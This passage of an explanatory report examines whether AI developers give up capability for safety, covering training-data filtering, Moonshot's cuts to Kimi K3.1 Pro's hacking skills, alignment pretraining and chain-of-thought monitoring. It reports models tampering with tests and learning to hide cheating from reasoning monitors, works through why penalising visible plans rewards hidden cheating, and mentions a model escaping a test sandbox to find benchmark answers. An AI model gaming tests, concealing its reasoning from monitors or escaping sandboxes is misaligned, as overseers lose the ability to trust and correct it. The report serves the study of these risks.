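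GSA's seven-day rule even puts a small burden on suppliers that accept worse performance for the sake of safety. A supplier has to report changes that materially degrade performance as well as changes that weaken its guardrails, so it would have to give the same notice for adding a safeguard that materially degraded performance as for removing one.

GSA's March draft came closest to an exception. It would have required suppliers of models that reason or act in several steps to give the government a summary of those steps, including the main decisions and the sources used. This could have encouraged developers to keep a model's chain of thought readable, even at some loss of performance. But the draft required only a summary, and a supplier could have had a second model write one without changing how the first was trained.

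## Training methods that give up capability

Purchasing rules and insurance policies mostly leave developers to decide how to train their models. Some training methods keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so nobody can recover it by switching off a filter. Others keep the model's written reasoning in a form people can monitor. Either kind can make a model less capable. We might expect companies to resist losing capability more than using slightly more computing power, because customers compare models by what they can do.

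### Training from human feedback

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 model, in three steps. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. In simplified form, this last step tried to maximise

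reward − β × drift + γ × recall

where reward is the reward model's score and drift is how far the answers have moved from those of the imitation stage. Recall is how well the model still predicts ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 originally learned from, and β and γ set the weight of each term.

OpenAI's training initially made its model worse at question answering and translation, a loss the company called an alignment tax. To recover the lost performance, OpenAI added a training term that rewarded the model for predicting text from its original training data. This worked better than increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

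Customers also preferred the result, so a method they would rather not have would be a better test of whether companies will give up capability for safety.

### Removing dangerous material before training

One such method is to delete dangerous material from a model's training text. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it. The filter searched for listed terms, then passed suspicious documents to a classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

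O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool, so the method protects much less when a model can look things up.

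Filtering takes little computing, but mistakes take a lot of time or computing to correct. Anthropic needed about two months to improve the biology filter on Claude Fable 5. A developer that deletes too much from the training text may have to train the model again. Training even a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, and the largest models take far more.

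### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a similar method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times larger. It planned to publish the model's weights, so it couldn't rely on a classifier that users could leave out. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning.

Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as this training increased. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the text used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

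Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test in which the model tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

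The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but would hardly stop an attacker who has several flaws to choose from. If success on each flaw is independent, an attacker with two would exploit at least one 96% of the time with the released model, compared with 99% without the cuts. Deleting data probably works less well against hacking than against weapons recipes because a good programmer can work out much of an exploit without having read about it.

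Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirm that a great deal of ability remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations in June because of its hacking ability, but five months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

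Kimi K3.1 Pro was better than K3 at nearly everything, including hacking, so customers who upgraded lost nothing they had before. It was worse at hacking than a version without the cuts to its hacking skills, which Moonshot did not release. Moonshot also fell behind a rival on its own hacking test. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%, which is above the released Kimi and below the version without the cuts.

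A security firm might choose DeepSeek's model for that reason, but most customers want help with ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for its model, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison with and without the cuts covers only exploits, so the effect on ordinary or defensive work is unknown, but any harm to ordinary programming was small enough to leave the model competitive.

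According to Maier, Moonshot said it didn't want open models to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot didn't promise to stay below a fixed level, so the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking. The company also had reasons to appear responsible. Constantin reports that the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers.

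### Does safety training weaken reasoning?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues gave this training to models that had already learned to reason. The models became safer but scored lower on reasoning tests. Their scores fell further when the training examples went almost straight to a refusal than when the examples included longer reasoning, which suggests that part of the loss came from teaching the models to think less.

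A newer method had a smaller effect on general ability. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about AI systems that do. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same general text, but in one case added invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in situations involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown.

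The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, while the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The test questions had inspired the documents, which might have made the test too easy, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which nobody had written documents. Deleting most text about AI reduced the 45% rate only to 31%. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a company could try this without retraining a model from scratch.

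Tice and colleagues found that average scores on seven standard tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points, which they called a minimal safety tax. Four points could still matter commercially, since Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than one point apart on Terminal-Bench. Leike's measure, the extra training computing needed to restore lost performance, would be more informative here. If restoring the four points took 5% more computing, the tax would be modest, but if it took twice the computing, few companies would accept it.

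The models were also small and had no special training in long reasoning. A model that picks the good action on a written test might not take it when acting as an agent. The experiment therefore shows that a method that needs few resources can change a model's stated choices with little loss of capability, but we don't yet know how well it works in the strongest reasoning models.

### Why grading the reasoning can backfire

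Readable reasoning helps developers catch cheating. In an experiment described in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a stronger model during reinforcement learning. The stronger model had to repair programs until they passed tests. It sometimes tampered with the tests instead, and its chain of thought often showed this with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that could read the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that had access only to the model's actions.

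If developers use such a monitor in training and lower the score whenever it finds a plan to cheat, the model can learn to hide its plans. Suppose a task earns 1 point if the tests pass, and the monitor deducts 1 point for reasoning that mentions cheating. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while cheating always works. On average, honest work earns 0.3 points, cheating openly earns 0 and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Training moves the model towards whatever scores best, which in this case is hidden cheating.

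OpenAI's experiment produced a milder version of this result. The penalised model cheated less often than an unpenalised one and solved more tasks properly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model discussed several ordinary repairs in its reasoning, then replaced a test with a line that did nothing. The monitor saw only the reasoning, so a developer who also checked the model's actions would have caught some of these cases.

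OpenAI concluded that the "small improvement to capabilities" might not be worth losing an effective way to monitor models, and advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought. But the raw reasoning may then contain material that a company doesn't want users to see. OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarize it for them, which takes some extra computing.

A developer can also make reasoning less informative without grading it. Every token costs money, so companies have reason to train models to think briefly. Training that rewards a model only for good answers might also change how it reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs and found no substantial decline in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning. The researchers warned that much larger runs might produce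 different results.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating, and built 13 evaluations to measure it. The score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and leaves 95% of innocent cases alone scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores zero.

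Larger models tend to be harder to monitor than smaller models of equal ability. They do more calculation for each token, so they can work out more of an answer without writing it down. A smaller model has to write out more reasoning to solve the same problems, which gives a monitor more to read.

A company could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI calls what the company gives up by doing this a "monitorability tax". The table gives an example with invented numbers.

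| Option | Computing per token | Tokens per task | Total computing | Tasks solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 2 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 70% | 0.80 |
| Large model, somewhat longer reasoning | 10 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 73% | 0.55 |

In this example, the company can measure the tax in computing or in performance. The small model needs 60% more computing than the larger one to solve 70% of tasks. If the company uses 16,000 units of computing either way, the small model solves 70% of tasks instead of 73%, but its reasoning is much easier to monitor.

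Users may also wait longer. Even if the small model generates tokens three times as fast as the large one, its 8,000 tokens take about 2.7 times as long as the large model's 1,000. OpenAI left this delay out of its comparison, although Leike would have counted it as a disadvantage in a product. The delay would matter much less for an agent that works overnight.

OpenAI reported that the loss of ability was small in its own tests, which used models whose training compute varied by up to a factor of 100. But it trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, so the loss could be larger in other work.

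The monitorability tax is in addition to the computing needed to run the monitor, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% for its internal agents. OpenAI wrote that developers may need to accept the tax as models become more capable and the stakes rise. It doesn't appear to have announced a product in which it chose a smaller model to make monitoring easier.

Asking a model follow-up questions may provide some of the same benefit with less computing. OpenAI asked models about what they had just done, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and monitored the reasoning that came before each reply. This made misbehaviour easier to detect, especially when the model's original reasoning was brief. The replies helped less because they revealed less about the misbehaviour than the reasoning did. A company could limit these questions to suspicious cases, so most traffic would need no extra computing.

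### Which companies leave reasoning ungraded

OpenAI now says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought. It also promised to publish monitorability results for future reasoning models, and added such results to its documents for several older models, including o3 and GPT-5. The promise applies only while monitorability remains an important part of the company's safety strategy.

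Anthropic says it works hard to avoid training on a model's chain of thought, for fear of teaching the model to hide its real reasoning. But when it trained Claude Opus 4, its staff had no settled view on whether avoiding this was a priority, and some of the training exposed the model's reasoning to grading.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to judge whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well. Developers can use this measure to check whether a change in training has made reasoning less readable, but it doesn't test models that are deliberately trying to mislead a monitor.

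### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally broke their own rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the scoring system in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected tasks involved office work, using a computer through its screen, and some science and mathematics. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training.

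Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to prevent most such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks. If 8% of episodes have a fault, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly contain at least one. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample that size would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. To find rare faults, a developer can automatically change only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the score changes.

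Anthropic traced the exposure of the chain of thought to several faulty settings in its training software. It fixed them during its April freeze on changes to training environments. Every environment and scoring rule must now follow an agreed specification, and the company added technical protections against further exposure.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made it too. OpenAI had searched its past training runs with an automated system it built to detect graded reasoning, and found that automated graders had seen the chain of thought in part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

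OpenAI then checked whether this had done any harm. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, so the models probably couldn't have raised their scores much by hiding anything. In separate experiments, the company deliberately graded reasoning, usually in more samples than the accident had affected, and the features it measured didn't change much. It concluded that the accident was unlikely to have made the released models substantially harder to monitor.

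That conclusion seems reasonable for common behaviour, but it is harder to be sure of for rare behaviour. Suppose a model would mention a worrying goal once in 1,000 tasks, and slight pressure from the graders taught it to leave the goal out. An average monitorability score would barely change, but the developer would have lost its main evidence of the problem. The fault can also spread if a company trains later models on the reasoning of an affected one.

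Neither company appears to have withdrawn or retrained a model because of these errors. Anthropic did discard three days of Mythos Preview's training in February, but because of other bad habits. Both companies focused on preventing further accidents, which takes far less time and computing than retraining a large model. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety case for its models didn't depend much on readable reasoning at the time, which helps explain the choice.

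### Has any company given up a large gain?

There seems to be no public example of a company knowingly giving up a large gain in capability to keep its model's reasoning readable. OpenAI described the gain it passed up in its experiment as small. The protections against accidental grading took staff time, and Anthropic's month-long freeze had other purposes as well.

Readable reasoning also helps developers build better products. During the training run that GPT-4o monitored, the model being trained found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. OpenAI's staff noticed both and fixed the tasks. A company that wants its model to write working programs would want to find such flaws even if it didn't care about safety. Avoiding strong pressure on the chain of thought is therefore partly good engineering, as InstructGPT was.

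The decision to keep a model's reasoning readable would be much harder if a less readable design worked far better. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses models that reason in a "latent space", passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. Each list can carry more information than a word, but people can't read it, so monitoring would suffer even if the developer never graded the reasoning.

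If such a model could do the same work with half the computing, staying with written reasoning would be a tax of 100%. Some companies may already have turned the design down without telling anyone. But a company that gave up that much for safety would have good reason to publicise it, as OpenAI did with its monitoring and delays in August.
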